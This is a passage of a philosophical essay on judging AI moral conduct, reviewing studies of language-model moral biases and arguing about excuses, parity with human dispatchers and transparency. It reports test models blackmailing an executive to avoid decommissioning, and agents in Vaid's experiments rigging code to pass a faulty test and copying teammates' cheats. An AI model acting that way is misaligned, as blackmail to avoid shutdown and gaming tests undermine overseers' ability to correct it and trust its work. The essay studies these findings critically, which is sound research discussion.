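Researchers have tested language models on moral questions more than any other systems. In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas posed a conflict between self-interest and the common good, and others between the best overall result and a moral rule. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 sometimes gave advice and sometimes answered as if they were a human participant.

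The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake. In the other dilemmas they showed more omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting. Suppose an ambulance is on its way to a man with a broken ankle when a child nearby stops breathing. A dispatcher with a strong omission bias would be reluctant to redirect the ambulance to the child, who needs it far more.

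It is debatable whether a stronger omission bias is always a fault. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and might say that the models give this distinction more weight than most people do.

In a second study, with nearly 500 people, Cheung and colleagues found that the models other than GPT-4o tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, even when rewording the question had reversed what "no" meant. A model with this bias might say "no" when asked whether to divert the ambulance to the child, and "no" again when asked whether to let it carry on to the man. The human participants didn't have this bias. No moral theory could justify it, since the wording of the question doesn't change the child's need.

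These studies measure judgement, since the models only answered questions. But a dispatching machine built on such a model might make a life-or-death choice based on how an engineer worded its instructions.

Models also treat groups of people differently. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced dilemmas about people who differed in protected attributes, such as race or gender. They found significant bias in every model, but its direction depended on the model and the dilemma. Open-source models had stronger preferences for marginalised groups. The models were therefore not just repeating society's usual prejudices. Even so, denying a caller an ambulance because of her race wrongs her, whichever group the model prefers.

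Developers have some control over biases like these. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on judgements and decisions that weren't specifically moral. Depending on the model, 17.8% to 57.3% of the answers fitted a known human bias. Larger models reduced bias by up to 39.5%, and more specific prompts by up to 14.9%. This somewhat supports Arvan's expectation that more capable machines would reason better, although a machine can reason well and still act on bad motives.

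### Good advice and good conduct

People often rate the moral advice of language models highly. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found that people rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of other people.

In the second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. Half of the advice came from GPT-4o and half from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

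The Decoder's headline goes further than the evidence. Dillion and colleagues measured how good the advice seemed to raters, who had no list of correct answers. The raters may just have liked the way GPT-4o writes. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* gives this explanation for a similar experiment, in which Aharoni and colleagues compared ten answers by undergraduates with ten by ChatGPT-4. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such research needs "a grain of salt" because the column's questions are so difficult. Raters who see one answer to one question also can't tell whether the model would give the opposite advice if the question were worded differently.

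Even if the advice was as good as it seemed, it would be weak evidence of how GPT-4o would behave. Someone can write well about honesty and still cheat on their taxes. An adviser usually has nothing to gain from the answer, but an agent may have a goal that conflicts with the right choice.

### Self-serving reasoning

People who stand to gain from breaking a rule often persuade themselves that it doesn't apply to them. Some language models have produced reasoning that looks very similar. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model reads a fictional organisation's emails. The emails show that a man called Kyle is about to decommission the model and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the decommissioning.

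One of them admitted that this could count as blackmail but called it "an ethical gray area". It then argued that its main purpose was to serve American interests, which it couldn't do if it no longer existed. Arvan feared this from machines that can choose how to interpret moral terms.

The test measures behaviour, because the model acts in the simulated organisation as well as describing what it would do. The model's motive is less clear. It may have been acting to preserve itself, or only to achieve the goal it had been given. Kutasov and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories tend to. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

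The researchers, most of whom work at Claude's maker, Anthropic, then tried to remove the misbehaviour through training. They used three tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct after different kinds of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| What the training examples showed | Approximate size | Misconduct |
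|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| An AI behaving properly in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

Examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little unless the AI also explained its choice. Examples of the AI giving advice worked best, even though the problems were other people's and the AI took no action itself. The quality of the advice was essential. A model had rewritten each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and without this step the misconduct rate was 19%.

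The advice training also improved Sonnet 4's behaviour in a separate, broader assessment, and it helped more than training on dilemmas like those in the tests. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to recognise the tests. Arvan is right that any set of results fits infinitely many explanations, but good behaviour in unfamiliar situations rules out some of the more worrying ones.

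After the advice training, a model facing the same choice about Kyle wrote that an AI that would blackmail people to avoid shutdown is "exactly the kind of AI that *should* be shut down". The statement is admirable, but the training had rewarded this kind of writing, so it is weak evidence that the model cared about Kyle. The fall in blackmail is better evidence, but only of how the model behaves.

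### How far good training carries over

Other Anthropic researchers are less optimistic. Lindsey, who leads work on what happens inside the company's models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). He reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found the same problem with their less successful methods. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kind of training. A dispatching machine could similarly learn never to put punctuality ahead of someone with chest pain, but still put it ahead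 of someone having a stroke.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, give grounds for more optimism. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery of users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

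However, all ten problems already had public tests. Developers can measure deception and flattery, try a remedy and measure again. They can't do this for a moral failing that nobody has noticed. Kutasov and colleagues likewise say they can't rule out that their tests miss situations in which Claude would do serious harm.

Machines' motives may also become harder to study. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its written reasoning may therefore leave out more of what influenced it. His team examines models' internal activity instead, partly to find out what they were "thinking" when they misbehaved. If this succeeds, an inquiry might eventually learn more about a machine's motives than about a human dispatcher's.

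### Copying a colleague's cheating

Human dispatchers might also start to cut corners because their colleagues do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents do the same, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed or report the problem, or it could cheat by making its program give the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

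Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

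One explanation is that the agents took acceptance as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Another is that they learned a working method from the record. This would explain why many agents copied even cheats labelled "rejected". In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

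If the agents really believed that the rule no longer applied, they would have something like the excuse of ignorance, but a poor one, because every agent's instructions stated the rule. Vaid also told some agents running another model, gpt-4.1, that the record only described what teammates had done. This barely reduced cheating, from 86% without the explanation to 80% with it.

Honest colleagues could reduce cheating if they spoke up in time. When the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 in groups of 84 agents. Once the cheat was labelled "accepted" in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A call centre would do well to hear objections to a new shortcut before its software records it as a success.

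Vaid also placed one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. All 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule on that one. But in a different experiment, where agents stayed in one conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

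These experiments measure behaviour directly, and they show that how well an agent behaves alone is a poor guide to how well it behaves in a group. Vaid tested no humans, so the experiments don't show that machines are worse than people in this respect. Not all models have this weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that how models rank may depend on the setting, since Hu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

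### Where the failures come from

Some of these failures seem to come from human writing. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that safety training had mostly failed to cover situations in which the model might resort to blackmail, so it fell back on what it had learned from text. They thought this more likely than that later training had accidentally encouraged blackmail. In one experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories in which AIs behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The original model may have learned this behavior from the many stories in which computers act this way, rather than from a human vice, since few people would resort to blackmail in the same situation.

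Developers create other failures. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably caused the omission bias and the preference for "no". The developers presumably wanted cautious assistants, and a habit of advising against things may have been a side effect. Training can also teach a model to cheat on tests if it rewards any program that passes. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't prevent this.

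A few failures have no human equivalent. A human dispatcher who thought the ambulance should go to the child would be unlikely to change his mind because a supervisor had reversed the question. Kutasov and colleagues also found that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, although they were supposed to be Claude. Nobody thinks to ask a human dispatcher the same question in reverse, so inquiries designed for human staff would probably miss such faults.

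These origins can overlap, since people also have an omission bias and training seems to strengthen it. But removing human failings doesn't guarantee a better agent. A machine that never gets angry or tired could still send ambulances to the wrong patients because of a flaw that training introduced.

Arvan predicts that a machine designed to imagine its future selves, fear regret and negotiate the meaning of moral terms would behave better than people. None of the systems in these studies was designed that way, so their failures can't refute his prediction. The studies bear more directly on his reasons for it. The blackmail supports his warning about learning from what humans produce, though the success of the advice training suggests that learning can also correct some of the damage.

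Vaid's results are more awkward for Arvan, who wants a machine to interpret moral terms partly by finding out what its community accepts. Vaid's agents cheated most when they could see that others had cheated and that the result had been accepted. Arvan could reply that cheats don't belong to the moral community, so his machine would ignore them. But the machine would then have to recognise another agent's shortcut as cheating even when the call centre's records listed it as a success.

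## Judging a machine's conduct by the human standard

Designed machines make moral mistakes too, so people will have to decide how harshly to judge one that is also a moral agent. According to the parity claim, they should judge it no more strictly than a human in the same situation. The argument for this runs roughly as follows, though the numbered form is a reconstruction and not any one philosopher's wording:

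1. What people can ask of an agent depends on its capacities, knowledge and role, not on its origin or what it is made of.
2. This machine has the capacities that ground human duties.
3. People rightly blame a human with those capacities only for falling short of what they could reasonably ask, not for every bad outcome.
4. Therefore, people should not blame the machine for more than they would blame a human in its place.

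An example shows the appeal of judging a machine by the human standard. Suppose one town has a human ambulance dispatcher and the next town has a machine. On the same night, each takes a call from a woman who says her husband has indigestion. Each asks the standard questions, gets reassuring answers and sends its town's only ambulance to someone else. Both husbands die of heart attacks. If an inquiry excuses the human, it needs a better reason to blame the machine than the fact that it runs on silicon.

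Critics can look for better reasons in the premises. For this purpose, assume that the machine's having been designed doesn't already excuse it.

### An agent built for the task

People expect more of professionals than of passers-by. A paramedic who bandages a wound badly has been careless, even though a passer-by who did the same would probably have done her best. Since developers built the dispatching machine only for this work, it may seem to owe callers more than a human would.

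The argument already allows for this, because it makes what people can ask of an agent depend partly on the agent's role. The fair comparison is with a trained dispatcher on duty, not a member of the public.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, describe Corti, a machine that listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate the risk of a heart attack. The operator still makes the decision, so Corti works in a morally important setting without having a moral role, much like a therapy dog in a care home. In his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Fabio Fossa argues that whether a machine has a moral role depends on the task. If a task requires moral agency from a human, handing it to an autonomous machine hands over the moral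 role too.

Being built for a role doesn't seem to give a machine further duties. A doctor whose parents raised her to be a doctor owes her patients no more than a colleague who entered medicine by chance. Human professionals also accept their duties when they take the job, which the machine never did.

Another contributor, Alejandro Rosas, asks for a stricter standard, under which artificial agents should never be free to abandon moral thinking for self-interested reasons, as humans sometimes do. But humans aren't morally permitted to do this either, and people blame a human dispatcher who takes a bribe. Rosas's demand makes more sense as advice to developers to build machines that nobody can bribe. A city could require this before putting a machine into service and still judge a machine that took a bribe as it would judge a human.

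### When greater ability means more blame

If a machine exceeds human capacities, people can presumably expect more of it. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan imagine a driver who must either swerve into a tree and kill the person in the car or continue and kill a child. A human driver has no time to think and acts on instinct, but they argue that an autonomous car could have time to weigh the moral considerations. If it had that time and still chose badly, it would lack the human driver's excuse.

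Suppose an ambulance service gets two calls at once and has ten seconds to send its only available ambulance. A human dispatcher can compare only what the callers have said. A machine dispatcher could also read both patients' medical records and find that the man reported to have indigestion had a heart attack last year. If it doesn't check the records and he dies, it has failed to do something that was easy for it.

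Supporters of parity should accept this harsher verdict. People already judge a radiologist who misses a tumour on a scan more harshly than a family doctor who misses the same tumour. They apply the same moral standard to both, asking whether each doctor did what they reasonably could.

Judging a machine by the standard of a human in its place is less favourable to the machine than it sounds. Comparing it with an ordinary dispatcher who has ten seconds to decide would excuse it too easily, so the comparison has to be with someone who has the machine's speed and access to records. No such human exists, but an inquiry can still establish which records were available and how long the machine would have needed to read them. The same standard may therefore lead to different verdicts on the machine and a human dispatcher.

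Differences in ability can also reduce blame. A human dispatcher might notice from a caller's voice that someone is threatening her, while a machine might be unable to. The machine would then have an excuse, but the city would have a reason not to let it take such calls.

Some people reject the second premise because they think machines lack the relevant capacities altogether. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who built GenEth, say in their reply that ethical machines don't have the qualities that make humans responsible. They consider this an advantage because they want designers and builders to take the blame. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly holds that people can require a machine's decisions to conform to human norms without giving it a human's responsibility.

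Neither view supports a stricter standard of conduct for machines, because the parity claim covers only agents that can be responsible. If the Andersons are right, an inquiry should report what went wrong with the machine but blame only people.

### Excuses that a machine can plead

People usually blame a human dispatcher less if he misjudges a call because he is at the end of a double shift, or panics because he has just heard a child die. Fatigue and panic can't excuse the machine's errors, so judging it by the same standard might seem to leave it with hardly any excuses.

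People excuse fatigue because it impairs attention and self-control, not because the tired person is human, so a well-rested dispatcher can't use that excuse. If nothing impaired the machine, judging it more harshly than an exhausted human who made the same mistake is consistent with parity.

By the same reasoning, the machine should get an excuse when something does impair it, even something that couldn't affect a human. Suppose a storm brings in 400 calls in an hour and the software automatically shortens its analysis of each one, or a damaged memory chip corrupts its estimate for one patient. Either problem reduces the machine's knowledge or control, as fatigue and panic do in humans.

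Duress could excuse a machine too, if there is something it cares about. A hacker might threaten to shut down the whole ambulance network unless the machine that dispatches ambulances sends one to his friend. If the machine gave in to protect its other patients, it would have as good a defence as a human dispatcher who did the same.

It would be harder to excuse a machine's conduct by appeal to personal ties. Arvan writes that he would save his daughter rather than a stranger in a driving emergency, and assumes most people would find this justifiable or at least excusable. A dispatcher who recognised his daughter's voice on one of the lines and helped her first might get similar sympathy. A machine has no daughter, and although it might come to favour a caller who thanked it every week, nobody would excuse a human dispatcher for that either.

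Missing information will often be the machine's best excuse. How good it is depends on the kind of ignorance, according to an account by the philosopher Rik Peels that *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) discusses. Suppose a patient is having a heart attack and the dispatcher doesn't know it:

- In *disbelieving* ignorance, the dispatcher believes that it isn't a heart attack.
- In *deep* ignorance, the possibility has never crossed the dispatcher's mind.
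- In *suspending* ignorance, the dispatcher has considered the possibility and not reached a view.

Peels thinks disbelieving ignorance and deep ignorance can excuse someone fully, but suspending ignorance can excuse them only partly. This is plausible, since someone who wonders whether a gun is loaded has a reason to check before pulling the trigger.

The account seems unfair to machines that work with probabilities, because it can treat a machine worse than a human for estimating a risk more carefully. If the machine put the chance of a heart attack at 15%, it neither ruled one out nor overlooked the possibility. Its ignorance most resembles the suspending kind, so it would have only a partial excuse, while a human who believed the caller without question might have a full one.

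However, the machine may have a better defence. If the other patient was much more likely to die without the ambulance, sending it to her was reasonable given the odds. If right and wrong depend on the available evidence, this justifies the decision, and the machine needs no excuse. A human dispatcher who had compared the risks could give the same defence.

### Which mistakes deserve blame

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, divide an artificial moral agent's mistakes into two kinds. A *mistake of intention* is about what the agent ought to do, such as pursuing the wrong goal or ignoring a limit on how it may pursue the right one. For example, a machine might steal paperclips because its goal is to collect as many as possible. An *instrumental mistake* is about facts, such as having a false belief, lacking common-sense knowledge or misjudging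 the consequences of an action.

Badea and Artus link each kind of mistake to a different part of the agent's reasoning, which helps engineers decide what to repair. The division is also a rough guide to blame. Mistakes of intention are more likely to deserve it, while agents can often plead ignorance for instrumental ones. But there are exceptions in both directions, as some examples show:

| What the dispatcher does | Kind of mistake | Verdict on a human or a machine |
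|---|---|---|
| Asks the standard questions and believes a caller who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion | Instrumental | Not to blame |
| Believes the same caller without asking anything, despite having time | Instrumental | To blame for not finding out |
| Suspects a heart attack but protects the punctuality record | Intention (goal) | To blame |
| Frees an ambulance by telling its crew to leave a patient on the pavement | Intention (limit) | To blame |
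| Takes "most urgent" to mean "closest to death", however slim the patient's chances | Intention (interpretation) | Depends on whether it should have known that people meant something else |

Mistakes of interpretation are especially important because, according to Badea and Artus, nobody can rule them out. Following Wittgenstein, they argue that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, so a clever machine can always find an interpretation that fits the words but people disapprove of. They call this the Interpretation Problem and think the risk grows with the machine's power to affect the world.

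They illustrate the problem with the flying wedge, an old tactic in American football. Players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule prohibited this, but it made the game dangerous and boring, so the sport banned it. Players who had used the tactic before the ban could say they had followed the rules.

This defence is less convincing in a call centre. A dispatcher who orders a patient to be left on the pavement can't excuse himself by saying that the manual doesn't mention pavements, because he knows what the manual is for. A machine with the capacities that the parity claim requires would know this too. But Badea and Artus add that people sometimes discover what they value only when something threatens it. The first dispatcher to try a new practice, whether human or machine, has a fair excuse if nobody could have foreseen the objection to it.

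Bad outcomes don't always involve an ethical or factual mistake. In *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, Aijaz separates ethical and factual grounds for challenging a machine's decision from what she calls empirical grounds. These include cases where the machine had the right information and understood it, but something unforeseen went wrong. If an ambulance gets a puncture on the way to the right patient, the city may want to review its procedures, but the dispatcher is not to blame, whether human or machine.

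It can be hard to tell whether a dispatcher has made a factual or a moral mistake, because the ambulance goes to the same wrong address either way. Badea and Artus suggest requiring the agent to justify its choice, and having developers supply the facts so that any remaining mistakes must come from the agent's moral reasoning.

An inquiry could use this second suggestion as a test, by replaying a call with the correct diagnosis added. Suppose the machine made 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and 90 of them disappear when all 100 are replayed this way. The other 10 are probably mistakes of intention. The machine deserves blame for the 90 only if it neglected to find out the facts. A human dispatcher couldn't take the same test, because he would remember the outcome of the original call.

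### Raising the standard for everyone

The parity claim starts from how people judge each other, but people may be too lenient. In *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking “natural” ethics*, Parthemore and Whitby agree that machines should face "no higher a standard than what human beings can achieve". But they argue that people are far too quick to excuse themselves and each other, and that both humans and machines should meet a higher standard than people now apply.

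Critics fault machines for failing to act, but people readily excuse their own inaction. One example Parthemore and Whitby give is the Uber car that failed to brake for a pedestrian in Arizona. They say they have more than once met people who would excuse a human for an equivalent failure. Parthemore and Whitby see no good reason for such leniency, since a lie of omission, for example, is still a lie.

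They also reject the defense that an act was the lesser of two evils. They believe few people would accept it from a machine, so people shouldn't accept it from themselves. Following Jean-Paul Sartre, they believe that people who say they had no alternative have nearly always overlooked one or refused to acknowledge it.

This warning is useful for a dispatcher with one ambulance and two calls. He could ask the next town for an ambulance, send a fire crew with a defibrillator, or tell the caller how to do chest compressions. But sometimes none of these is possible. If he then sends the ambulance to the more urgent patient and the other dies, it is hard to believe he has done anything wrong.

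People who accept an excuse from humans but not from machines could satisfy Parthemore and Whitby's argument from consistency by becoming either stricter with humans or more lenient with machines. Parthemore and Whitby's own standard is extremely demanding because it requires the right motives, means and consequences. No dispatcher can guarantee the right consequences, so this requirement fits poorly with the idea that humans must be able to meet the standard.

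They are more persuasive when they suggest that taking responsibility for mistakes may matter more than assuring oneself that one has avoided them. Suppose an automated dispatcher realises that it has sent the ambulance to the wrong patient. It should tell the supervisor, send the next free ambulance and record the error without waiting to be asked. If it altered the record instead, it would commit a second wrong, and people could blame it for that even if the original mistake was excusable. This standard could apply to both humans and machines.

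Parthemore and Whitby doubt that existing machines can take responsibility except in a loose, metaphorical sense. An apology would be weak evidence that they can, because software can easily produce the right words, although *AI Apology* (2024) describes apologising for a moral violation as a test of the offender's moral capacity. It would be stronger evidence if a machine regularly reported mistakes that nobody else had noticed and stopped making them.

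### Whether fallible moral machines are worth building

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would prefer that nobody had to judge such machines. They argue that developers who want to prevent harm should make machines safe rather than moral. A sensor on a lift door or a guard on a lawnmower can prevent harm without the machine reasoning about ethics. They call for a moratorium on the sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

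Van Wynsberghe and Robbins consider an objection similar to the parity claim. Humans are also unpredictable and harmful, but society still gives them moral roles, so the objection is that machines shouldn't be treated differently. They answer that society restricts dangerous people, for example by imprisoning them, and that most of us assume a random person won't harm us on purpose. Neither point separates humans from machines by much, since a city can restrict a machine more easily than it can imprison a person, and people could come to make a similar assumption about a machine with a good record.

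Formosa and Ryan reply that safety isn't enough when a machine must weigh one person's safety against another's. A robotic triage nurse without enough medicine for everyone has to choose who gets it, and no sensor can determine who should. They also see a need for moral machines where inaction would allow harm, or where safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. In all these cases, they see the need only if leaving the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

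The dispatching machine clearly has to weigh one person's safety against another's. A simpler machine that always sent the ambulance to whoever called first would still favour one patient, without considering either patient's needs. It is less clear that the dispatching machine meets the added condition, because humans have long managed to dispatch ambulances. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could recommend keeping the human dispatcher and giving her a tool like Corti. Formosa and Ryan would then have to show that she would still be too slow or make too many errors. The machine's errors don't settle the matter, since people would die because of the dispatcher's errors too.

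Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also question whether a machine could be morally better than people. They argue that such a comparison requires a moral truth to measure against, which many philosophers deny exists. Formosa and Ryan answer that, even without assuming such a truth, we can see that a life-and-death decision is better if it takes moral considerations into account. Their answer shows that deliberation is better than instinct, but not that a given machine deliberates well.

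The dispute hardly matters for many calls, because nearly everyone agrees that a cardiac arrest should come before a broken wrist. It matters more when people disagree, for instance about whether to put a child before an old man who is slightly sicker. A claim that the machine handles such cases better than a human may mean only that its choices match its developers' opinion.

Even a morally superior machine could have a drawback. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins fear that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose their own moral skills. Formosa and Ryan take this seriously but think it would be perverse to reject better decision-makers so that people could keep making worse decisions. They point out that people would still get plenty of practice making moral decisions in the rest of their lives. They seem to be right about dispatching, because few patients would accept a higher risk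 of death so that dispatchers could maintain their moral skills.

### Advertising a better conscience

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote the computer scientist James Gips, who wrote in 1994 that few humans live flawlessly as moral saints, "But a robot could". Arvan also hopes that his design could make machines morally better than people. It may seem unfair for supporters of moral machines to promise this much and then, when a machine makes a mistake, ask people to judge it no more strictly than a human.

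The two positions are compatible if "better" means the machine meets the human standard more often. Arvan says his machines would make better choices "by our very own lights", so he uses human standards too. Anyone who says the dispatching machine makes half as many errors as people must also count errors the same way for both.

A true advertisement can still weaken an excuse, but only because the machine has the ability advertised. If the developers say that the machine checks every patient's medical records, and it can, nobody can defend it by saying that a busy dispatcher might forget to. If the machine had no access to the records, the excuse would still hold, and the developers would have misled the city. Similarly, a surgeon doesn't become more blameworthy because her hospital calls her the best in the country.

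An advertisement may also be accurate overall but misleading about particular kinds of cases. Arvan himself later warned that removing some human faults could magnify others. A machine might make half as many errors overall and still treat very old patients worse than any human dispatcher would, and its good record elsewhere would not excuse that.

The developers' promise matters most for judging the decision to buy the machine. If the city replaced its dispatchers because the developers had promised a moral saint, a few ordinary lapses would undermine the case for the purchase, even if each was excusable. Developers who sold the machine as better than a person cannot defend themselves well by saying it did no worse than a person would have, though that is a fair defence of the machine.

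## How safe and how transparent a machine must be before it may act

Before a city lets a machine dispatch ambulances, it has to decide what standard the machine must meet. People usually demand that they be able to find out how the machine reaches its decisions and that it make fewer errors than the people it would replace.

### Opaque people and opaque machines

Most current AI uses neural networks, which learn their own methods of deciding, and their developers often can't explain a particular choice. In 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can produce a full explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks.

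Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that such demands for transparency are a double standard, because people can't fully explain their decisions either. A lender may form an opinion of an applicant within seconds, partly from his clothes, and later cite the applicant's income as the reason for the decision. Judges sometimes decide what outcome would be fair and then search for a precedent to support it. The reasons lenders and judges give may be good, but they don't reveal how the decision was reached.

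Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of explaining behaviour. We take the *intentional stance* when we explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, for example by saying that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house. We take the *design stance* when we explain how a system's parts work together, which in Mary's case would mean describing her brain. We don't expect people to explain their decisions that way, and Zerilli and colleagues think we shouldn't routinely expect it of machines either. An insurer's program could instead show a driver which facts raised her premium, or that she would have got the cheapest rate if a smaller share of her driving had been at night.

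A dispatching machine could meet this standard. Suppose it passes over a man with chest pain, and he dies. Engineers could rerun the call with different details and tell his family that the machine would have sent him the ambulance if he had been unconscious. A human dispatcher could hardly give a more precise account, and she might be mistaken about her own reasons.

Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry more about opaque machines than opaque humans because they falsely believe they understand how other humans decide. That would explain why people demand more transparency from machines, but there might still be a better reason for the demand.

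### Whether machine opacity is more dangerous

Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, offers such a reason. He sets out the argument he opposes like this:

1. Opaque machines are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore, the concern is mistaken.

Hill rejects the second premise. Even if machines are as transparent as people, their hidden processes may be more dangerous. The hidden processes in human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so they are stable, much the same in everyone and comparatively safe. No human decision-maker would turn the universe into paper clips, but some researchers fear that a machine might do so as a way of following its instructions. Machines also change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different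 goals.

His argument would hold without the paper clips, because he also worries that machines will produce new kinds of discrimination and new ways to hide it. A human dispatcher may take callers with certain accents less seriously, and supervisors know to check for that. A machine might give less weight to calls with the background hiss of a cheap phone, which nobody would think to check for. The language models that changed their moral advice when researchers reworded a question had a similarly unfamiliar fault.

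Hill's reply is convincing for a machine that nobody has used before. But a city buys a particular product, and Hill himself says the difference might disappear if people had observed one kind of AI for a long time and found it as predictable as humans. Suppose the city's machine has handled five million calls with no change to its software. Its hidden processes have therefore stayed the same, and they are more uniform than those of human dispatchers because every copy is identical. Engineers can also replay one call a thousand times with different accents and phone lines. As this evidence accumulates, there is less need to see inside the machine.

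However, a software update may change how the machine makes decisions, so some tests have to be repeated. Five million ordinary calls are also weak evidence of how it would respond to a chemical attack. People have a poor record in disasters too, but dispatchers have some idea of how a frightened colleague behaves.

### When engineers need to look inside

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard on other grounds. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed with 189 people on board. An automatic system relied on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the plane's nose down. To prevent another crash, investigators needed to know that the design let a single faulty sensor have this effect. An explanation from the intentional stance, such as that the system "believed" the nose was too high, would not help them do that.

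Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design explanations can matter for people too, for example when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But brains are harder to examine than programs, and much harder to change. Because people control how they design machines, they are more responsible for what machines decide than for what other people decide. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that machines should, by default, meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

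Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that explanations from the intentional stance are sometimes unavailable. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a complicated combination of pixel values that doesn't match any belief a person could state. Other software can produce a readable approximation, but nobody can check whether it matches what the network does. They think we then have to rely on design explanations. This seems optimistic, since engineers who can read every number in a network may still be unable to predict its next decision. If neither type of explanation works, we can only test the machine thoroughly or not use it.

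The plane crash is a good reason to let investigators examine a machine after an accident, but a weaker reason to require the machine to explain every decision to everyone it affects. Zerilli and colleagues also want decisions to be as transparent as is feasible without unreasonable sacrifice, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much to give up for transparency. Suppose a machine that engineers can inspect makes 15,000 errors in a million cases, while an opaque one makes 10,000. Inspection would then have to prevent at least 5,000 errors to be worthwhile. Whether it could do so depends greatly on the kinds of errors the opaque machine might make.

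### A million cases and one shared fault

Suppose a country has a million cases a year in which two callers need the only ambulance, and someone dies each time the ambulance goes to the wrong caller. Human dispatchers err in 2% of these cases, and one dispatcher's error doesn't make another's more likely. They will make about 20,000 errors a year, with a standard deviation of 140 (roughly how far a year's total typically falls from the average). The total will almost always be between 19,500 and 20,500.

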